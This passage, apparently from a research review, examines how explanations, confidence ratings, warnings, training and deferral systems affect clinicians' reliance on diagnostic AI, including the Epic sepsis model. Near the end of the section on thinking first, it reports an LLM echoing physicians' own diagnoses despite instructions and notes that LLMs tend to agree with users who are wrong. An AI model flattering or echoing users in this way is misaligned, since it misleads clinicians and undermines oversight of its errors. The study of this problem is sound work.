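The net effect is positive when *a* is above about 52%, and at 90% it is +3.4 points. The results table in the same paper gives larger effects. With explanations, accuracy rose 6.3 points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) when the AI was right and fell 4.9 points (from 14.3% to 9.4%) when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations break even at 44%, and the net effect at 90% is +5.2 points. The table is probably more reliable than the abstract, because its figures match the overall gain of about 3.3 points that the paper reports, while the abstract's would give only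 1.9.

Most of the harm came from the wrong advice rather than from its explanation. Students who had started with the right diagnosis gave it an average probability of 79.9% before they saw wrong advice. Afterwards they gave it 35.7% if the advice came without an explanation and 21.3% if it came with one. Explanations were most useful to students who had started with a wrong diagnosis and then received right advice. They then gave the right diagnosis 88.4% with an explanation and 74.6% without one.

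To see whether students were giving the AI too much weight, Khanna and colleagues compared them with a simple rule. Let *b* be the probability a student first gives to the diagnosis that the AI then recommends, and *m* the AI's accuracy. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the four other diagnoses, her new probability should be:

new probability = b·m ÷ [b·m + (1 − b)·(1 − m)/4]

A student who had given that diagnosis 5% should raise it to 36% if the AI is 73% accurate. The researchers ran the calculation backwards to find the accuracy that would justify each student's change of mind:

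| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Students overrated the AI even without explanations, and explanations made it seem more accurate whether it was right or wrong. The gap in apparent accuracy between right and wrong advice grew only from 8.1 to 9.0 points, so explanations barely helped students tell the two apart. The benchmark is rough because it treats a student's first opinion and the AI's advice as independent evidence, although both come from the same case description. But the gap between right and wrong advice doesn't depend much on where the benchmark lies.

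### A higher average with a weaker safeguard

On the abstract's figures, explaining the outputs of a 90% accurate AI would, per 1,000 cases, add about 39 right diagnoses where the AI was right and lose about five where it was wrong. This seems a strong argument for showing explanations if a hospital cares only about the total number of right diagnoses.

But hospitals keep clinicians in charge partly so that someone can catch the AI's errors, and explanations made the students worse at this. After wrong advice without explanations, the students put a probability of only 14.3% on the right diagnosis, and explanations cut that by a third. A more accurate AI would make fewer errors, but students shown explanations would still be less likely to catch each one.

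The calculation also counts every wrong diagnosis as equally harmful. At 90% AI accuracy, the net benefit would disappear if the harm from a diagnosis lost to wrong advice were more than about eight times the benefit of one gained from right advice. This could happen if the AI erred mainly on rare, dangerous diseases. A hospital therefore needs to know which AI errors its clinicians miss, as well as how many.

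The participants were students working through written cases, not doctors responsible for patients, so the exact figures may not apply on a ward. The arithmetic still shows how a study can correctly report that explanations improve accuracy even when they make human oversight worse.

### Text and saliency maps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with AI suggestions such as "pneumonia", which were right 70% of the time. Twenty suggestions came without an explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

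Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with a map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Participants also liked the text explanations best. They thought the AI with saliency maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same image classifier produced the suggestions for both. A hospital that chose an explanation by asking staff which they found most useful could end up with the one that made errors hardest to catch.

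Three radiologists separately rated how factually correct each explanation was. A system can describe an X-ray accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and many participants agreed with the AI. In another, it wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanations helped participants spot the mistake.

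A bad explanation can be useful if it accompanies bad advice. When good explanations accompanied correct advice and bad explanations accompanied wrong advice, participants who saw both a text explanation and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than participants who saw no explanation. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Improving the text explanations could make a system less safe if they also became more convincing for wrong diagnoses.

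Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to include explanations of every quality, so their experiment does not show how often poor explanations would expose a real system's errors. A hospital would have to measure this on its own system.

### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports the experiments behind the Columbia article on fluent explanations. In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation from an LLM.

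The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had the AI's help.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The harm was roughly 1.6 times the benefit in every row. Some displays seem to have been more persuasive than others, but none was clearly better at helping people tell good predictions from bad ones. People shown LLM text still had the highest average accuracy, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

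A separate image model classified the mole, and the LLM then wrote reasons for that classification. In one case, the image model labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, and the LLM wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was irregular enough for the claim to look plausible. People who compared the text with the photograph could have become more convinced of the wrong answer.

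In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of many different skin conditions and typing in up to three diagnoses. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed their accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the lead author's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

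This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Before they saw the AI's output, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. The AI was wrong on two or three of the 12 cases each physician saw. At 11.5% accuracy, about three in four physicians would already have been wrong on all of those cases, so the AI's errors could not have lowered their accuracy. Replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered a physician's accuracy either.

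The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the view that clinical experience offers some protection. Columbia DBMI describes the effect as fading sharply, but not completely, with training. That is a safer summary than saying that clinicians catch the AI's errors.

The finding that physicians did best with the prediction alone is also uncertain. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction and its confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw LLM text. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of adding the text. Physicians' confidence also tracked their accuracy better with LLM text (r = 0.494) than without AI (r = 0.084), which matters because physicians who know when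 they are unsure can ask for a second opinion.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the best result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

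Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

The details do not support that conclusion well. GPT-4 also made more correct diagnoses when asked to reason step by step, 16 out of 20 instead of 15. That one extra case is worth five points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations. But it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. They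 note that this removed the cases where AI support mattered most.

Radiologists also did not reject more wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw little or no explanation. As far as this experiment shows, the benefit came from a larger amount of right advice, or from radiologists accepting more of it, and not from better detection of errors.

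*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested an AI that explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. The AI looked for recognised signs of melanoma and diagnosed the disease if it found at least two, then named the signs and outlined them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions first without AI, then with its diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. The paper reports that the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Because the explanations came last, practice may have contributed to the rise in confidence. An eye-tracking study of such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports better accuracy too.

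This design has an advantage over text that an LLM writes afterwards, because the AI's diagnosis depends on the signs it names and a dermatologist can look for each of them in the outlined area. But a rise in trust does not show whether dermatologists make these checks. The review by Rosenbacke and colleagues (2024) has the same limitation. It examines the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust, and even on trust the studies it covers had conflicting results.

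Explanations may also help some clinicians and hinder others, which an average can hide. Nicolson and colleagues (2025) studied how ten sonographers responded to AI explanations and found large differences between individuals. With so few people, the average is weak evidence of how another sonographer would respond. A hospital that introduces explanations would need to check whether particular staff do worse with them.

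### When is an output worth checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer an account that could explain why results vary so much. As Bjelogrlic and colleagues summarise it, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the output cheaper than accepting it blindly. A doctor pays for a check in time and effort, and she pays for blind acceptance when the output is wrong. One way to write this down is that a check is worthwhile if:

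c < e × d × L

Here *c* is the time the check takes, *e* the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal an error, and *L* the harm from following a wrong output, expressed as an equivalent amount of time. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 20 cases, a check would reveal four errors in five, and following a wrong output does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of a doctor's time. The check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or four minutes. A radiologist should certainly spend ten seconds looking at a marked spot. A doctor who would need 15 minutes to rework an LLM's diagnosis from the patient's notes might reasonably skip the check, unless an error could do much more harm than assumed here.

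An explanation can make checking more attractive by lowering *c* or raising *d*. If an LLM cites a potassium level and links to the laboratory result, the doctor can check the level in seconds. But an explanation can also make her think the AI is less likely to be wrong, which makes checking look less worthwhile. When the AI was wrong, Khanna's students acted as if its error rate were about 24% without an explanation and 21% with one. By this formula, the explanation reduced the apparent value of a check by about a seventh.

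Explanations also take time to read. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds on one with a text explanation, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly with the text.

Even an easy check is useless if its result is the same for right and wrong outputs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations did not help people who were judging cars tell right advice from wrong. It points out that the explanations described how the system had reached its advice but gave no additional evidence about the car. A doctor likewise needs evidence about the patient to tell whether advice is right.

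How much a check tells her depends on how often each result occurs with right and wrong outputs:

odds that the output is right, after the check = odds before × (share of right outputs with this result ÷ share of wrong outputs with this result)

Suppose a saliency map highlights the relevant part of the lung for 90% of an AI's right outputs and 45% of its wrong ones. If the AI is 90% accurate, then of every 1,000 outputs, 90 right ones and 55 wrong ones will have maps that highlight somewhere else. An output with such a map still has a 62% chance of being right, so the radiologist should look more closely but not reject it because of the map alone. If the AI were only 70% accurate, as in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, the chance would be 30%. Clinicians who learned to reject such outputs in an experiment like that could make needless errors with a more accurate system.

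### Which explanations can clinicians check?

Clinicians can best check an AI output when its explanation points to something they can examine themselves, such as an area of an image, a dated laboratory result or a swollen leg. The evidence should also distinguish the suggested diagnosis from the main alternatives. For example, breathlessness fits both pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, so confirming it does not help a doctor choose between them.

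In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) offer a theory of over-reliance. They suggest that a doctor may accept wrong advice because she hasn't thought of another diagnosis, even if her trust in the AI isn't excessive. In their account, an explanation that only supports the AI's answer leads her to look for more support. If the explanation also names a plausible alternative and the evidence that would decide between the two, it prompts her to look for that evidence. For example, when the AI suggests pulmonary embolism, the explanation might name pneumonia as the main alternative and a CT angiogram as the test that would show whether there is a clot.

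Pham and colleagues present no new data, and the closest test is in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. Radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed the top one in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong, far more often than the other groups followed wrong advice. The comparison is not exact because GPT-4 made more errors in this format, on partly different cases. The lists also justified each diagnosis but did not necessarily include what would rule it out. Still, the result suggests that naming alternatives may not be enough, and that a ranked list may make the first answer look more carefully considered than it is.

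Probabilities alone do not solve the problem either. A doctor who sees a 60% probability knows to be careful, but not what to check. In Khanna's study, some students saw a probability for each of several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.1 points for students who saw one diagnosis.

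Clinicians need a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the AI reached its answer, for some checks but not others. A clinician can verify a cited laboratory result even if it played no part in the AI's answer. But to find out whether the AI relied on a letter at the edge of an X-ray, she needs an explanation that would reveal it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when she takes it as evidence that the AI has no such fault.

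A doctor can check only the inputs to a risk score. She can confirm that the model used the right age and the latest lactate result, and she may notice that it lacks something she knows about the patient. To judge the score itself, she has to rely on tests that compare the model's past predictions with what happened to many similar patients.

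## Which training, displays and workflows improve reliance?

Explanations mostly lead clinicians to follow more of an AI's advice, right or wrong. Hospitals and developers can try other measures, such as warning clinicians about doubtful outputs or asking them to think before they see the advice. Some of these have the opposite weakness and make clinicians reject more advice of every kind. If a measure raises *q*, clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong, but lowers *p*, their accuracy when it is right, it improves final accuracy only if:

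(1 − a) × rise in q > a × fall in p

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a change in training, display or workflow that lowers clinicians' accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right must raise it by more than nine points when the AI is wrong to improve overall accuracy.

### Warnings about doubtful outputs

In an earlier trial, Qazi and colleagues found that AI training did not prevent automation bias in physicians. They then tested warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone, and the other also saw two cues.

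To set realistic expectations, the first cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets before the recommendation appeared. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for the recommendation itself, based on the average rating from three LLMs. According to the trial's registration, red meant an average below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange meant an average at or above that level but below 100%, and green meant 100%. A caution accompanied the light even when it was green.

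Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, physicians given sound advice scored 14 points higher than those given flawed advice, so the cues might close about half of that gap, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light improved their scores or the general accuracy figure alone would have been enough.

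The traffic light can warn a physician only about errors that the rating models do not share. The trial's protocol lists the rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 also gave the advice. This may have mattered little in the trial, because the errors were planted and GPT-5.1 could recognise them as wrong, but on a ward it would be rating its own mistakes.

An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong outputs in 1,000, and the traffic light turns red for 80% of the errors that the raters do not share and for 10% of the correct outputs. If the raters share none of the errors, 830 outputs have no red light, and 20 of those (2.4%) are wrong. If the raters share half of the errors and never flag those, 870 outputs have no red light, and 60 (6.9%) are wrong. Without the light, a doctor would face an error rate of 10%,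 so the light would reassure her far more than it should. The *ClinEdge* cases showed that shared errors are a realistic worry.

The benefit would also be smaller with a more accurate AI. If the cues helped only where the advice was wrong, they raised scores on those three vignettes by about 15 points each. With an AI that errs in one case in ten, the same effect would raise the average score by 1.5 points. If the cues also lowered scores by one point wherever the advice was correct, the gain would shrink to about 0.7. Doctors would also spend time on false warnings. In the example without shared errors, 90 of the 170 red lights would appear on correct outputs.

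### Confidence ratings

An AI can also give a confidence rating with each output. The rating is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of outputs rated at 60% confidence are correct.

Suppose an AI gives 800 yes-or-no answers with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. If those confidence levels are calibrated, 760 of the first group and 120 of the second are right, or 880 in all. A doctor who is right 80% of the time on both groups, and who knows only that the AI is 88% accurate, would do best to always follow it. If she can see how confident the AI is in each answer, she can follow it on the 95% answers and use her own judgment on the rest. She would then get 760 + 160 = 920 cases right, compared with 800 on her own and 880 for the AI alone.

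A 60% rating should therefore make her trust her own diagnosis or order another test, but only if she is better than the AI on those cases. They may be difficult for her too, and if she is right on only 55% of them, she gets 110 right where the AI would have got 120. Bad calibration causes the same kind of loss. If the AI is actually right on 85% of the cases it rates at 60%, she would lose ten correct answers by ignoring it.

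The clinical evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists did not benefit on average from seeing an AI's probabilities. The cues in the nudge trial were probably easier for physicians to interpret. A doctor who sees "72%" has to decide whether that is high or low, whereas a red light means that the rating is below the AI's usual accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues tested showing people an AI's probabilities on two non-medical tasks, with small groups. On visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for every possible answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for people who saw an LLM's explanation. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups received advice from different models. On law school admission questions, people corrected more errors with LLM explanations (47.5%) than with probabilities (35.0%), and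 those who saw probabilities were no more accurate overall (47.0%) than those who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%). The explanations may have helped more there because people can check a verbal argument line by line. Neither task is close enough to diagnosis to show which display a hospital should choose.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing rule makes users think before they can accept advice, for example by recording their own answer first. It is meant to stop doctors from anchoring on the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises their result as less over-reliance but more effort.

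Answering first takes effort and can also lower accuracy, as it did in the photograph experiment. Suppose a forcing rule raises *q* from 40% to 50%, so that clinicians catch a quarter more of the AI's errors, but lowers *p* from 95% to 93%. If the AI is 90% accurate, final accuracy falls from 89.5% to 88.7%. A hospital might still accept the lower accuracy if the errors clinicians catch are the dangerous ones.

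*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting the AI before and after physicians wrote their own answers. In the winter of 2024–25, 70 American physicians worked through up to six of the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used. They used GPT-4, which had detailed instructions for working with a physician. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, physicians wrote their answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them in with the case. The AI responded with its own analysis and a table of where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, with comments for and against each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. Those in the AI-first group could also ask for the comparison.

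Physicians scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's output before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving an initial answer. The second group's initial answers averaged 75%. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). That group was also slightly faster, averaging 631 seconds per case compared with 723, after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

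Thinking first took longer and did not produce better answers. But this does not show that it is useless as a safeguard, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report results separately for right and wrong advice. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, and when an AI is that good, anything that makes physicians follow it more will raise their scores. The trial's closest measure of harm is the change in the AI-second group's score for the diagnosis and next steps, with the score rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

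Some of the gain over the 75% baseline may also have come from taking a second look, because the baseline was the same physicians' first answers. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the contrast with the earlier trial, in which physicians with ordinary GPT-4 gained little. But their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

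When physicians in the trial entered their own answers with the case, the AI tended to repeat them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. A doctor's mistake could therefore reappear as what looks like the AI's independent view. The software could avoid this by running the AI's analysis without the doctor's answers and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

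Discussion with the AI has a similar problem. One participant pointed out that the AI had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, and the AI agreed and corrected itself. The correction was right, but LLMs also tend to agree with users who are wrong, so a doctor who challenges an AI's answer cannot treat its agreement as confirmation.

### Material for checking an output

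Another approach shows clinicians confirmed cases to compare with their own patient. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested this with chest X-rays in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*. If the AI suggested a collapsed lung, for example, the display added four X-rays in which physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The two "factors" are that the software has to find suitable images and the doctor has to see the resemblance herself. The images aren't meant to explain why the AI chose its diagnosis, so they don't need to be faithful to the model.

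In the experiment, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each judged 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 possible findings. They saw some X-rays without AI and others with one of three AI displays. The AI was right on two thirds of the X-rays. The table gives the physicians' average accuracy.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
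| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples raised physicians' accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right and not at all when it was wrong. The five-point gain is uncertain because the margins of error are about 12 points either way. Solomon and colleagues report 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but that is the accuracy when the AI was right. Accuracy over all the X-rays would be about 55%, lower than the 67% the physicians would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

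Physicians did just as badly on the "AI wrong" X-rays when they had no AI, so these images were probably hard to read. The experiment therefore had little chance of showing that examples protect against wrong advice. The display is also limited because it shows examples of only the diagnosis that the AI suggests. If pneumonia and fluid in the lung look alike on an X-ray, four examples of pneumonia will seem to confirm a wrong suggestion of pneumonia. The experiment did not include examples of both conditions, which would give the doctor a way to choose between them.

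A system that combines several kinds of data could instead show what each kind suggests. A doctor might see that the X-ray points to pneumonia but the blood tests do not, and look more closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea by asking 240 lay people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, and others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. The AI was right 75% of the time whether the two verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement could not be used to tell whether it was right.

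People still took agreement as a sign that the advice was right. When the two verdicts agreed and people could see this, they followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference. People overrode wrong advice in 46.7% of cases when they could see the conflict and 46.2% when they could not.

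Doctors may make better use of conflicting verdicts, because they know more about X-rays than most people know about cars. In a real clinical system, agreement between verdicts may also be a sign that the output is right. But both car verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, and the raters behind the traffic light in the nudge trial could also agree and be wrong. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what a conflict means for the system's reliability. This would avoid false reassurance from agreement, but the experiment did not test such a display.

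### Training

Courses on AI could teach clinicians to get better answers from a system and to recognise bad ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* appears to test the first of these. The trial ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025, and 58 physicians completed it. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and half, chosen at random, could use an LLM as well as their usual resources.

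Physicians with the LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case. The benefit was much larger than in the trial by Goh and colleagues, whose participants received no such training.

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had received the training, including those who could not use the LLM, so the comparison shows the effect of LLM access among trained physicians, not the effect of training. Physicians without an LLM scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the American trial. The Pakistani physicians therefore had far more to gain, which may explain why the trials' results differed. Even after training, physicians did not accept all of the LLM's good advice, since the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

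To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to assign some physicians to take it and others not to, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. A good course should raise *q* without lowering *p*. A course that consists mainly of warnings about AI errors could easily lead physicians to follow fewer right outputs as well as fewer wrong ones. The course in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues took 20 hours, which is a lot of clinical time for an effect that nobody has isolated.

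### Who is responsible for the decision?

If doctors feel less responsible for decisions that software contributed to, reminding them of their responsibility might make them check more carefully. Liu and Wu tested three ways to do this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a trial published in July 2026. Chinese physicians diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from licensing exam questions. For each vignette, they recorded a diagnosis, saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could revise their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

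Before the vignettes, one group read that physicians bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no statement about responsibility. Each group had 24 physicians after exclusions.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
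|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. Reminders shown when physicians disagreed with the AI raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) over the control group. This is a large effect for a short message, and the timing makes sense because the physician then has a specific question to resolve.

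There are good reasons to wait for a second trial, though. Liu and Wu do not separate the results for right and wrong advice, so the reminders may have made physicians accept more good corrections without helping them resist bad ones. The shared-responsibility group also agreed with the AI and revised its answers more often than the control group did, at rates not significantly different from those of the reminder group. Yet its final accuracy was 22 points lower than the reminder group's. Part of that difference could be due to chance, because each group had so few physicians.

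The last column is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it presumably compares average confidence with average accuracy. A physician who was 70% confident in every answer and right in 70% of them would have no gap, even though she could not tell which answers were wrong. The reminder group's gap of 0.040 can hardly be an average over individual answers, because the group got more than a quarter of them wrong. For an average that small, physicians would have to be almost certain when they were right and have almost no confidence when they were wrong.

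The reminders would not help when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree. They could also lose their effect with repetition, as Liu and Wu acknowledge. Nobody in the trial could be sued, so it tested only what physicians do after reading about responsibility. They may act differently when a hospital or court holds them responsible.

### Systems that pass uncertain cases to a clinician

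The measures so far leave every decision to the clinician. A deferral system divides the cases instead. In the simplest version, the software decides a case if its confidence is above a threshold and passes the case to a clinician if not. The accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

final accuracy = k·A + (1 − k)·H

Here *k* is the share of cases that the software keeps, *A* is its accuracy on those cases, and *H* is the clinicians' accuracy on the rest. In the earlier example, the software would keep the 800 cases it rates at 95% and pass the 200 it rates at 60% to clinicians. Overall accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80, or 92%. A doctor could match this by making perfect use of the confidence ratings, but the system does not depend on her doing so.

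Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate such a rule would have been on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer if the probabilities of its top two answers were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the answer that a participant had given after seeing the probabilities. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants. The improvement would have come mainly from keeping more of the AI's right answers (95.0%, compared with the 75.8% that participants followed). The rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors (31.2% instead of 37.5%). The researchers devised it after the experiment, so it may do less well on new puzzles.

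A more elaborate system also learns where clinicians are strong. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and colleagues (2020) on detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained a model to do best on the slides that pathologists find hardest and to learn when to ask a pathologist. This addresses the weakness in the confidence example, where handing over a case is pointless if the clinician is even less likely to get it right. But the system needs a record of how clinicians judge such cases without AI, and that record will go out of date as the staff changes.

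Such a system is no longer decision support, in the sense used here, for the cases it keeps, because it leaves the clinician nothing to decide. In the example, it would be wrong on 40 of the 800 cases it keeps, and no clinician would see those errors. Having clinicians review all 800 cases would not necessarily help. With the *p* of 95% and *q* of 40% from the invented table, they would correct 16 of the 40 errors but change 38 right answers to wrong ones.

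That arithmetic is persuasive only if the errors are about equally harmful and the software's confidence stays accurate. If the software were used on a new kind of patient, it could give wrong answers with high confidence many times before anyone noticed. To find such errors, a hospital would have to keep sending clinicians a random sample of the cases the software would otherwise decide alone, and have them judge those cases without seeing its answer.

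## What has been seen when AI is used in daily care?

In most of the experiments so far, volunteers judged a few dozen cases at most and knew researchers were studying how they made decisions. Of the 140 studies Strong and colleagues reviewed, 121 reported favourable results, but many took place in controlled settings and relatively few examined patient outcomes.

Daily care differs from these experiments in several ways, not all of which make AI more dangerous. A good image-reading system is wrong far less often than the AI in a typical experiment, though most of a sepsis model's alerts may still be false. A doctor on a ward has other patients waiting, but she can examine the patient, which no participant in a vignette study can do. She also uses the same tool for months, and may learn when it tends to be wrong or may simply get used to dismissing its output.

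### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. The model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases. It missed two thirds of the cases, and only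 about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

The benefit to doctors was smaller still, because they had often recognised the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late, and explaining individual scores could not have made that a good use of her time.

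But an explanation might have revealed one of the model's faults. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor usually orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection, so her suspicion could raise the score. If she then took the score as confirmation, she would be counting her own opinion twice. In another large American health system, the alert arrived a median of zero minutes before the onset of sepsis.

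Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what the model should predict. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83. Clinicians needed to know how the model defined sepsis to understand its score, just as they needed to know how the pneumonia model defined death.

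Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in the hospitals where a working alert would be most useful. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports weaker performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

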